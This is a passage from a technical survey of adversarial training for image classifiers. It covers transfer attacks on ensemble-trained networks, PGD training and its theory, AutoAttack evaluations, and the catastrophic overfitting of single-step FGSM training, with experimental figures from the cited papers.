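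The ensemble-trained networks were harder to fool, but later attacks succeeded on them too. The table gives the success rates of attacks on the same three networks that relied only on transfer. The attacks in the first three rows used six source models, including the other two ensemble-trained networks, while those in the last row used four ordinary networks.

| Attack | Inception v3, two fixed models | Inception v3, three fixed models | Inception ResNet v2, two fixed models |
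|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2017 | 15.4% | 15.0% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary iterative, 2017 | 18.6% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Momentum, 2017 | 37.6% | 40.3% | 23.3% |
| Momentum with further techniques, 2022 | 91.3% | 90.1% | 86.6% |

The last row comes from *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022), which reports even higher average success for its own method. Earlier, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reported a transferred attack that cut an ensemble-trained Inception v3's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%, and recommended training on full iterative attacks instead. The defence it proposed was also broken when *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used a white-box attack to reduce the defended model's accuracy to 0.1% at 16/255.

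*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for the networks' early success. It maps the parts of an image that most influence each network's prediction. Ordinary networks relied on similar regions, but defended networks relied on different ones, so a perturbation fitted closely to an ordinary network often missed the regions that most influenced a defended network's prediction.

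Their attack therefore looks for a perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image. Computing a gradient for every copy would be slow, but a small shift hardly changes the gradient at corresponding points of the image. The attacker can compute one gradient and blur it with a grid of weights W, which turns FGSM into

x′ = x + ε sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)),

where ∗ denotes the blurring operation. The strongest version, which combines blurring with other techniques, fooled eight defences 82% of the time on average by transfer alone. The eight included all three ensemble-trained networks. Much of the networks' earlier resistance thus came from their difference from the source models, and harmful perturbations still existed within the budget.

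Training against other models' attacks may still help when attackers cannot repeatedly query the target, for example because a login system would catch them after one failed attempt. *PubDef* (2023) considers such attackers and assumes they can use any public model for the same task. The defender knows the public models too, and *PubDef* reports that its defence also works very well against attacks from public models it did not anticipate. But defences also face new attack methods. The ensemble-trained networks of 2017 withstood examples from unfamiliar models, then failed against examples computed with better methods.

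## Why training on several small steps succeeded

Iterative attacks defeated the networks trained on single-step examples, so the obvious remedy was to train on iterative examples instead. When Kurakin and colleagues tried this on ImageNet in 2016, training took far more computation, the networks did not become robust, and their accuracy on clean images fell significantly. The team guessed that resisting such a large class of inputs might need much larger models.

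A year later, Mądry and colleagues succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with PGD, which is almost the same attack. The main difference is that PGD starts from a random point within the allowed perturbation range. They argued that PGD comes close to solving the inner maximisation, that training on its examples lowers the worst-case loss, and that the network must be large enough to fit those examples.

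### Many maxima of nearly equal height

The loss around an image can have many separate peaks within the perturbation budget, and gradient steps lead to one near the starting point. If the peaks differed greatly in height, PGD would often stop at a low one, and training on its examples might not lower the high ones.

Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each dataset, started PGD from 10⁵ random points around each image, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary networks and networks trained on PGD examples, although the losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks.

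The attempts reached more than one peak. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image, so the linear approximation predicts a lower loss at those points than at the clean image. FGSM cannot reach such a point, because it maximises that inner product.

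Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does. Robustness to PGD would then mean robustness to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, but they had found none in 10⁵ starts.

The near-equal heights were observed in particular networks and do not hold for every way of training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied a defence that needs little computation and penalises differences between the class scores of randomly paired clean images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a network with this defence was 62.4% accurate under a standard 40-step PGD attack. Its accuracy fell to 29.1% with 200 larger steps, and to 4.1% with 10,000 random restarts. For some images, only a few of the starting points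 led to a high loss. Under the same three attacks, the accuracy of a PGD-trained network fell only from 95.2% to 92.7% and then 88.0%.

The attack may also have made the peaks look more uniform than they are. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked the networks of Mądry and colleagues with a version of PGD that adapts its step size. This version reached a higher average loss than PGD with momentum and a fixed step size. The fixed-step attack's loss tended to level off too early, whatever the step size.

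### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

Finding a bad perturbation is only half the problem, because training must then change the weights so that the worst-case loss falls. For one image, write this loss as

φ(θ) = max L(θ, x + δ, y),

where the maximum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget. Each update treats the attacked image as fixed, although a change in the weights also moves the worst perturbation.

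Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut under certain conditions. The set of allowed perturbations must be compact, which a max-norm budget guarantees. The loss must be differentiable in θ, with a gradient that varies continuously with both θ and δ. The rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h is then

φ′(θ; h) = max h·∇_θL(θ, x + δ*, y),

where the maximum runs over every δ* that attains the highest loss. If there is only one such perturbation, a small enough step against the loss gradient there lowers the worst-case loss.

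Neural networks break these conditions, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, put kinks in the loss. Because the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, Mądry and colleagues expect training never to land exactly on one. PGD also finds only local maxima, so they apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the worst loss in that region. This is still useful if that point is a true adversarial example, but it guarantees nothing about the rest of the budget.

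A further difficulty arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that the gradient at any one maximiser, if nonzero, gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss φ. Their proof shows that φ rises when the weights move along this gradient, but with several maximisers it does not follow that φ falls when they move the opposite way. Suppose perturbations A and B both give the highest loss, 2, and raising a certain weight by 0.1 raises the loss at A by 0.1 and lowers the loss at B by 0.1. If training on A lowers the weight by 0.1, the loss at A falls to 1.9 but the loss at B rises to 2.1, so the worst-case loss increases.

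The landscape study found many peaks of nearly equal height, so near-ties of this kind may be common. They do little harm if lowering one peak usually lowers the others too, or if a later attack from a new starting point finds the peak that rose. The experiments support the method better than the theorem does, because the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training. FGSM training has no such support, because on a curved loss its single step may not end at even a local maximum, and the gradient there may be unrelated to the worst case.

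### Capacity and the results of 2017

A robust classifier has to separate the whole boxes of allowed perturbations around the training images, not only the images themselves, so the boundary between classes may need a much more complicated shape than an ordinary classifier's. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a series of convolutional networks, starting with one that had only two filters in its first layer and doubling the size each time. The smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained on PGD examples they predicted the same class for every image. Larger networks reached lower losses on the same attack. These results fit Kurakin and colleagues' guess about network size.

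The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet, a network whose layers add their output to their input, and a version with layers ten times as wide. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 on the full test set. Both PGD attacks take steps of 2/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | R+FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal width | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Normal width | PGD-7 | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
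| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, a symptom of label leaking, and neither classified any image correctly under PGD. Even the wide network with ordinary training did better, with 4.1% accuracy under seven-step PGD. Extra width didn't help FGSM training against PGD, although it raised both clean and robust accuracy for PGD training.

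The wide FGSM-trained network was still 95.0% accurate under R+FGSM, even though that attack's random step had exposed the masked gradients of the ImageNet networks. The gradient at the clean image was therefore probably not the main problem. A full-length step seems to have overshot the harmful points that steps a quarter as long reached.

The PGD-trained networks were less accurate than the FGSM-trained ones on FGSM images but far more accurate under stronger attacks. When the attack went from one step to twenty, the wide network's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points with PGD training and by 95 with FGSM training. The PGD-trained network still classified only 45.8% of images correctly under the twenty-step attack, which Mądry and colleagues called far from satisfactory.

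Their MNIST result was much higher. They trained with 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, and the network kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. Part of this success is peculiar to MNIST. The trained network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes ReLU(ax − b) for each pixel value x, where a and b are constants, so it returns zero for every dark pixel and ignores small changes to it. This works well on digits that are nearly pure black and white, but a colour photograph has few pixels that a network can safely ignore. Building the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, gave no robustness.

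### Why small steps are harder to evade

Suppose that, along the gradient-sign direction, the loss is 0 at the data point, rises linearly to 3 at a distance of 0.4ε, falls back to 0 at 0.8ε, and stays there. FGSM steps straight to ε, where the loss is 0. Training on that example changes almost nothing, even though the network fails badly at 0.4ε.

With steps of 0.25ε, the length that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the attack first reaches 0.25ε, where the loss is 1.875. The slope still points outwards, so the second step goes to 0.5ε, where the loss is 2.25. That point is just beyond the peak, so the slope there points back towards the image and the third step returns to 0.25ε. The attack keeps alternating between these two points. It never reaches the peak, but every example it supplies has a high loss, and an update that lowers the loss at either point will usually lower the peak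 as well.

Training with these steps could in principle fail too, if the whole hill fit within the first 0.25ε. To rise to 3 and return to 0 within a full step of length ε, the loss needs a slope of at least 6/ε on one side of the hill. To do so within 0.25ε, it needs a slope of at least 24/ε. With shorter steps, the loss must therefore curve more sharply, which presumably makes this solution harder for training to find, though not impossible.

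Images offer the attack another advantage, because they have many dimensions. Take two pixels and let u and v be their changes as fractions of ε, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss changes by

u + 0.4v − 2uv.

At the clean image, both slopes are positive, so FGSM moves to the corner of the allowed box at (1, 1), where the loss is 0.6 lower. An attack that takes steps of 0.25 and recomputes the gradient after each one first moves to (0.25, 0.25). The slope for v is negative there, so the attack reverses v and keeps increasing u. After six steps it reaches the corner at (1, −1), where the loss is 2.6 higher than at the clean image, the largest increase possible within the budget.

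### Iteration or variety

Kurakin et al. and Mądry et al. had both blamed the failure of single-step training on the lack of variety in its examples. FGSM examples lie at the corners of the allowed box, whereas PGD examples can lie anywhere in it. Perhaps training on PGD examples makes networks robust because it covers this wider range of perturbations.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested that idea by removing the interior points. They ran PGD-10 as usual, then pushed every pixel change to +ε or −ε before training on the image. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, repeated each experiment with five random seeds, and evaluated the networks against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

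| Training examples | Position in the allowed box | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | Anywhere | 50.48% ± 0.20 |
| PGD-10, pushed to the corners | Corners only | 50.64% ± 0.23 |
| FGSM | Corners only | 0.00% ± 0.00 |

Restricting PGD to the corners made no measurable difference, while FGSM training ended with no robustness in any run. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that the key is using an iterative procedure to find a corner with a high enough loss, and that diversity is not crucial.

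The two-pixel example shows how this can work, but the single-hill example does not, because pushing its end point out to the corner would move it to ε, where the loss is 0. If the harmful points of real networks were mainly in the interior of the box, training on corners should have failed. PGD's advantage in this experiment must therefore come mostly from choosing better signs for the pixels.

The experiment leaves some kinds of variety possible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the box of allowed perturbations has about 10⁹²⁵ corners, and PGD may well visit a wider selection of them than FGSM does as the weights change. A random start cannot be the source of this variety, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion started PGD from the clean image during training, having found that a random start brought no improvement on the datasets they studied.

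### Independent attacks on PGD-trained networks

Many defences had failed under new attacks, so the 2017 figures needed outside confirmation. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 defence of Mądry and colleagues and measured 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, which agrees with the original 45.8%. They also tested the cascade training of Na and colleagues, which uses single-step examples together with iterative ones made in advance on another network. Its accuracy was 15% at half that budget. Iterative examples seem to help much less when they are not made against the current network as it trains.

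Mądry and colleagues had also published their networks and challenged other researchers to attack them. By 2020, according to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the best attacks submitted were only about two percentage points stronger than PGD with restarts.

Croce and Hein then wanted to replace such case-by-case evaluations with a fixed test that needs no tuning. They identified two weaknesses in the usual PGD attack, its fixed step size and its loss function. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best point found so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

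The problem with the loss is one of scale. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it can cause the same zero gradients as in the voting classifiers. Croce and Hein therefore introduced a loss that does not depend on scale:

−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the true class, the maximum runs over all other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, which cancels. Across 43 networks, the most effective fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the usual loss and 50.47% with the new one. Auto-PGD lowered these figures to 54.00% and 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

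AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD on each of the two losses with two other attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB uses gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. Square Attack queries the network up to 5,000 times per image and doesn't use gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points.

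Adversarial training held up much better than most alternatives. Andriushchenko and Flammarion read these results as showing that standard PGD training gave the best max-norm robustness of any published method, apart from methods that also used unlabelled images. They note that AutoAttack typically lowered reported accuracies at 8/255 by only two or three points. AutoAttack became the common way to measure robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists AutoAttack accuracies for more than 120 models. Because even AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, the leaderboard also gives the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved for each model.

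### Multi-step training on ImageNet

After 2017, it was still unclear whether training on PGD examples would work on ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* describes the first attempt at that scale, by a team that included Kurakin and Goodfellow. They trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean and PGD images, using 53 graphics processors for about six days. The strongest of their white-box attacks took up to ten steps towards a chosen wrong class. Under that attack, the network's accuracy at 16/255 was 3.9%, only slightly better than the 1.5% of the step-LL-trained network of 2016.

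Their own method, adversarial logit pairing, seemed to do far better, with a reported accuracy of 27.9% under the same attacks. It penalizes any difference between the class scores of a clean image and those of its adversarial version, to encourage the network to represent the two alike.

This claim failed under longer attacks. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* started from the team's own evaluation code and found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. An attack of up to 1,000 steps towards random target classes reduced the released model's accuracy to 0.6%. The attack needed more steps than on an ordinary network because the penalty had made the loss bumpier close to the image, but both networks were ultimately about equally vulnerable. The team acknowledged the result and replied that its published figures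 came from other, unreleased models.

Mosbach and colleagues therefore trained their own models on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They also attacked a released model for that dataset, cutting its accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6% with 400 steps and 100 restarts. In their own runs, adding the penalty to full PGD training raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, adding it to mixed clean and PGD training raised robust accuracy from 7.3% to 10.5%. They could not tell whether such gains reflected true robustness or only a loss surface that was harder to search.

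Plain PGD training turned out to work on ImageNet. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-152 using 30 PGD steps of one grey level each, with the total change limited to 16 grey levels per pixel. The network kept 52.5% accuracy under ten PGD steps and 39.2% under 2,000, and the attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Adding layers that smooth the network's internal features raised the two figures to 55.7% and 42.6%. These attacks aimed at a random wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake, so accuracy would be lower under an untargeted attack.

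The same network also resisted transferred attacks. Xie and colleagues ran the five best attacks of the 2017 competition with a budget of 32 grey levels and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all five. The plain ResNet-152 scored 43.1%. The winning defence of 2017, which relied partly on ensemble-trained networks and was built for budgets of at most 16, scored 0.04%.

Xie and colleagues reached 39.2%, compared with 3.9% in the earlier attempt, after several changes, including a different network, three times as many attack steps and much larger batches. They also left clean images out of training. Mądry and colleagues' objective contains only worst-case losses, so mixing in clean images departs from it, and this may also have held back the 2016 attempt. When Mosbach and colleagues replaced half the PGD images with clean ones on Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy fell from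 16.3% to 9.4%. Xie and Yuille's later work on batch normalisation also suggests that mixing reduces robustness. On CIFAR-10, however, robust accuracy was almost the same without clean images (6.7%) as with them (7.3%), so mixing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Computation, large budgets and late training

Computation grows almost in proportion to the number of attack steps. With 30 steps, Xie and colleagues needed 31 passes per image, and training their ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors. Making the model robust also lowered its accuracy on clean images, from 78.9% with ordinary training to 62.3%.

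Taking fewer steps is the natural way to reduce computation, and it works well at moderate budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared training with one, two and ten steps on CIFAR-10, again using five seeds and a 50-step test attack. These runs were separate from the corner experiment.

| Training attack | Budget | Length of each step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
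| FGSM | 8/255 | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.02% |
| PGD-2 | 8/255 | 4/255 | 82.2% | 48.4% |
| PGD-10 | 8/255 | 1.6/255 | 81.9% | 50.0% |
| FGSM | 16/255 | 16/255 | 73.8% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 16/255 | 8/255 | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD-10 | 16/255 | 3.2/255 | 60.3% | 33.2% |

At 8/255, two-step training came within two percentage points of ten-step training. At 16/255, the two-step average was only 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 14 points across seeds, so some runs must have kept much of their robustness while others lost nearly all of it. Two-step training at 16/255 uses steps of 8/255, the same length at which FGSM training failed in the first row of the table. The network may be learning to make each long step ineffective in the same way, although the table alone is not enough to prove this.

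Even when the attack uses enough steps, longer training does not keep improving robustness. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further adversarial training makes networks less robust on test images. This overfitting caused a large loss of robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, training for as long as possible does surprisingly little harm.

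Stopping training early worked best. None of the other standard remedies that Rice and colleagues tried, such as regularisation and data augmentation, did significantly better on its own. Early stopping alone also matched the gains of almost every recent refinement of adversarial training. A new method may therefore look better than PGD training only because the PGD network was trained for too long.

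This gradual decline, known as robust overfitting, seems separate from the sudden collapse of FGSM training. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty that prevented the collapse and trained for more than 30 passes through the data, robust accuracy on test images still fell slightly.

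## Catastrophic overfitting: the sudden loss of robustness during training

PGD training produced robust networks, but it was slow. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran the published CIFAR-10 code of Mądry and colleagues on their own hardware for *Fast Is Better Than Free*, and training took about 83 hours. To save time, researchers returned to single gradient steps, first in "free" adversarial training and then in FGSM training with a random start. Both methods produced networks that resisted PGD. This work also showed how plain FGSM training fails on CIFAR-10. The network first becomes fairly robust, then loses all its robustness within a few epochs, often within one. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

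### "Free" training and the random start

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues proposed free training in *Adversarial training for free!* (2019). It saves time by using each backward pass twice, once for the attack and once for the weights. As Wong and colleagues describe it, training starts with a perturbation δ of zero and then proceeds as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add δ to them.
2. Run one backward pass that computes both the input gradient and the gradient with respect to the weights.
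3. Move δ by the full budget ε along the signs of the input gradient, and clip it to the budget.
4. Update the weights with the gradient from the same pass.
5. Repeat all this m times on the same batch, then go on to the next batch without resetting δ.

Each repetition takes about as long as a step of ordinary training, so training makes m times fewer passes through the data to compensate. With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took about 11 hours, and Shafahi and colleagues reported 46.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 under 20-step PGD with ten restarts.

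This result was odd, because free training takes full-length FGSM steps, and training on such steps had left the networks of Mądry and colleagues with no robustness at all. Wong and colleagues looked for the difference and settled on the starting point. When free training moves to a new batch, it starts from a perturbation made for other images. Such a perturbation is unlikely to be a good guess for the new ones, so they suspected that any non-zero start would do. Their own method treats each batch in four steps:

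1. Draw a random change for every pixel value, uniformly between −ε and +ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the randomly changed image.
3. Move every change by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip the result to the range from −ε to +ε.
4. Update the weights once on the resulting image.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation size of 8/255, using 50-step PGD with ten restarts as the test attack. The table gives averages over three runs.

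| Training attack | Start | Step α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| FGSM | Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM | Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM | Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

A random start does not help if the step is too long. With a step of 2ε, every pixel's perturbation ends at +ε or −ε wherever it started, as in plain FGSM. With the step of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommend, only about 62% of the perturbations end at ±ε.

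The paper's claim that this training is as effective as PGD training is based on a comparison with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published. Wong and colleagues also trained a network on seven-step PGD with their own faster set-up, and it reached 50.7%, 4.6 percentage points higher than their best single-step result. Training took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for the single-step network.

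In the best-known results of 2020, Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 in 6 minutes on one graphics card, and an ImageNet network to 43% at 2/255 in 12 hours on four. Free training had needed 52 hours for the same ImageNet result. On CIFAR-10, most of the gain over the original 83 hours came from half-precision arithmetic and a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily to a peak and then falls back to zero. Both techniques speed up any kind of training. With them, PGD training and free training also reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so using a single step made training a little under three times as fast.

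Masked gradients had misled earlier evaluations, so a good score against PGD was not fully convincing. Wong and colleagues therefore trained two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, one with single-step training and one with PGD training, and used an exact solver to check whether any perturbation within 0.1 could change a prediction. The solver certified 96.8% of the test images for the single-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network. Masked gradients can't inflate these figures because the solver doesn't search by gradient. However, the checks covered perturbations only a third as large as those allowed in training.

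### The random start that failed in 2017

Tramèr and colleagues had already tried training with a random start in 2017. They trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. It scored over 90% against R+FGSM but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

In R+FGSM, the random step and the gradient step each moved a pixel value by exactly ε/2, so the total perturbation of each pixel was −ε, 0 or +ε. Wong and colleagues drew the starting perturbation from the whole range between −ε and +ε and took a longer gradient step. To separate the effects of these two changes, they trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 with all four combinations of starting method and step size, ten times each.

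| Random start | Gradient step | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly ±0.15 (2017) | 0.15 (2017) | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| Exactly ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

The uniform start accounted for most of the improvement, and the longer step helped only in combination with it. Results with the 2017 recipe had a standard deviation of 36 points around a mean of 35%, so some runs ended with little or no robustness while others ended with a good deal. The single network of 2017 may therefore have been an unlucky run of an unreliable method. Researchers disagree about why the uniform start helps. Wong and colleagues credited the wider variety of examples, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion credited the smaller average size of the perturbation.

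### The course of a collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the test accuracy of one ResNet-18 as they trained it on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 for 30 epochs. The training worked for more than 20 epochs. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, about what such a network scores on clean images.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, saw the same collapse at epoch 13 of a 200-epoch run. They went back to the network saved at epoch 12, trained it for four more epochs of 196 batches each, and measured it batch by batch:

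- **Up to batch 140,** the network was robust, and longer FGSM perturbations did more harm than shorter ones, as they should.
- **From batch 140 to batch 392,** accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Accuracy under FGSM rose, and it was almost the same whether the perturbation had 20%, 60% or 100% of its full length. The whole FGSM direction had become nearly harmless.
- **After batch 392,** accuracy under PGD stayed at zero and the input gradients grew quickly. Perturbations of 20% length now did more harm than full-length ones.

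The collapse took about 250 weight updates, or 1.3 epochs, and involved both of the faults that can defeat a single step. First the gradient pointed in a useless direction, and later a full step overshot harmful points close to the image.

The network rarely recovers by itself, because FGSM no longer finds the perturbations that training would have to correct.

Other papers report the same pattern at different points in training. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under PGD fell to almost zero after 19 epochs on CIFAR-10, with a similar fall on CIFAR-100. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports collapses at around 30 and 180 epochs. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) describes the failure on MNIST without calling it catastrophic overfitting. The single-step attack grew stronger early in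 training and then weakened rapidly.

### Why the training loss gives no warning

Until the collapse, the loss on FGSM examples approximates the worst-case loss well. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss before epoch 23, so the two did not diverge before the collapse. During the collapse, the FGSM loss falls, so someone watching only the training loss sees an improvement.

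Testing on held-out images doesn't reveal catastrophic overfitting if the test attack is also FGSM. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that accuracy under FGSM jumps on both training and test images. The best clue in FGSM accuracy records is the size of the jump, since a network seldom doubles its accuracy in one epoch so late in training. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it, which may be an earlier sign.

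A stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting immediately and with very few images, because accuracy against it falls to zero. Wong and colleagues run five-step PGD on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch. If accuracy on that batch suddenly drops, they stop training and keep the network from before the drop. This check adds almost no training time.

Early stopping raised the robust accuracy of plain FGSM training at 8/255 from zero to 38.9%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.2% to 71.1%. The best random-start version reached 46.1% robust accuracy. The stopped runs took 7.9 minutes instead of 12.4, so they ended at about epoch 19 of 30. The learning rate was then still near three-quarters of its peak, so these networks missed most of the final phase of small updates, which probably explains their lower clean accuracy.

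The loss of robust accuracy is greater at larger perturbation budgets. With early stopping at 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% robust accuracy for random-start training and 30.65% for PGD-10 training. This comparison understates the gap, because PGD-10 training did not collapse and reached 33.24% without early stopping.

### When the collapse happens

Whether catastrophic overfitting occurs depends mostly on the perturbation budget ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 networks for 30 epochs at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. A random start with a step of 1.25ε extended this range only to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. The 2020 result at 8/255 was therefore just within the range where training with a random start worked.

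The safe budget is not the same for every dataset. The table shows robust accuracy without early stopping, again from Andriushchenko and Flammarion.

| Dataset | Budget | Plain FGSM training | With random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.02% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% |
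| ImageNet | 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

On SVHN, the random start did not prevent the collapse even at 8/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did slightly better than random-start training at both budgets that Wong and colleagues used. Their ImageNet result therefore owed little to the random start, because plain FGSM training did not collapse at such small budgets. At 6/255, the random-start network collapsed after about three epochs and the plain one did not, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. This reversal may be due to chance, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs, which take a lot of computation.

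The training images also affect whether collapse occurs. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused it by modifying ordinary image datasets. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) split a training set by the size of each image's gradient and trained on the subsets with ATTA, a single-step method, using a perturbation limit of 12/255 and step sizes of 15/255 and 18/255. Training collapsed on the images with large gradients but not on those with small gradients.

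A longer step strengthens the attack up to a point and then triggers the collapse. With a perturbation budget (ε) of 8/255, Wong and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255 and was zero for steps above 11/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who trained for 200 epochs, saw the random-start method collapse at a budget of 8/255 when the step was longer than ε, and at 16/255 when it was longer than ε/2. The longest safe step was 8/255 in both cases, so the step's length seems to matter more than its ratio to the budget. A shorter step avoids the collapse, but the training examples then tend to stay well inside a large budget, and the network is trained little on the strongest perturbations.

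These two studies disagree about a step of 10/255 at a budget of 8/255, which was the best choice in the 30-epoch runs but led to collapse in the 200-epoch runs. Both used the same dataset and type of network, but Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli used larger batches and a learning rate that stayed high for the first 100 epochs. Plain FGSM training also collapsed slightly earlier in their runs, above 5/255 instead of above 6/255. Longer training gives the collapse more time to happen, and a short cyclic schedule can end before it does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that such a schedule works as a hidden form of early stopping. The comparison can't separate the effect of training length from that of learning rate, because both changed.

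Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in small, shallow networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters at 10/255, and its robustness collapsed around epoch 6. The problem also affects methods other than FGSM. Free training kept 45.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but had none left at 16/255. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network on one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to the nearest class boundary and moves each image only slightly beyond it. At 8/255, that network began to lose robustness at epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, so the fall can also be fairly slow. Researchers still disagree about what connects these conditions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that a systematic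 explanation is missing, and they offer one.

### Relation to overfitting and to gradient masking

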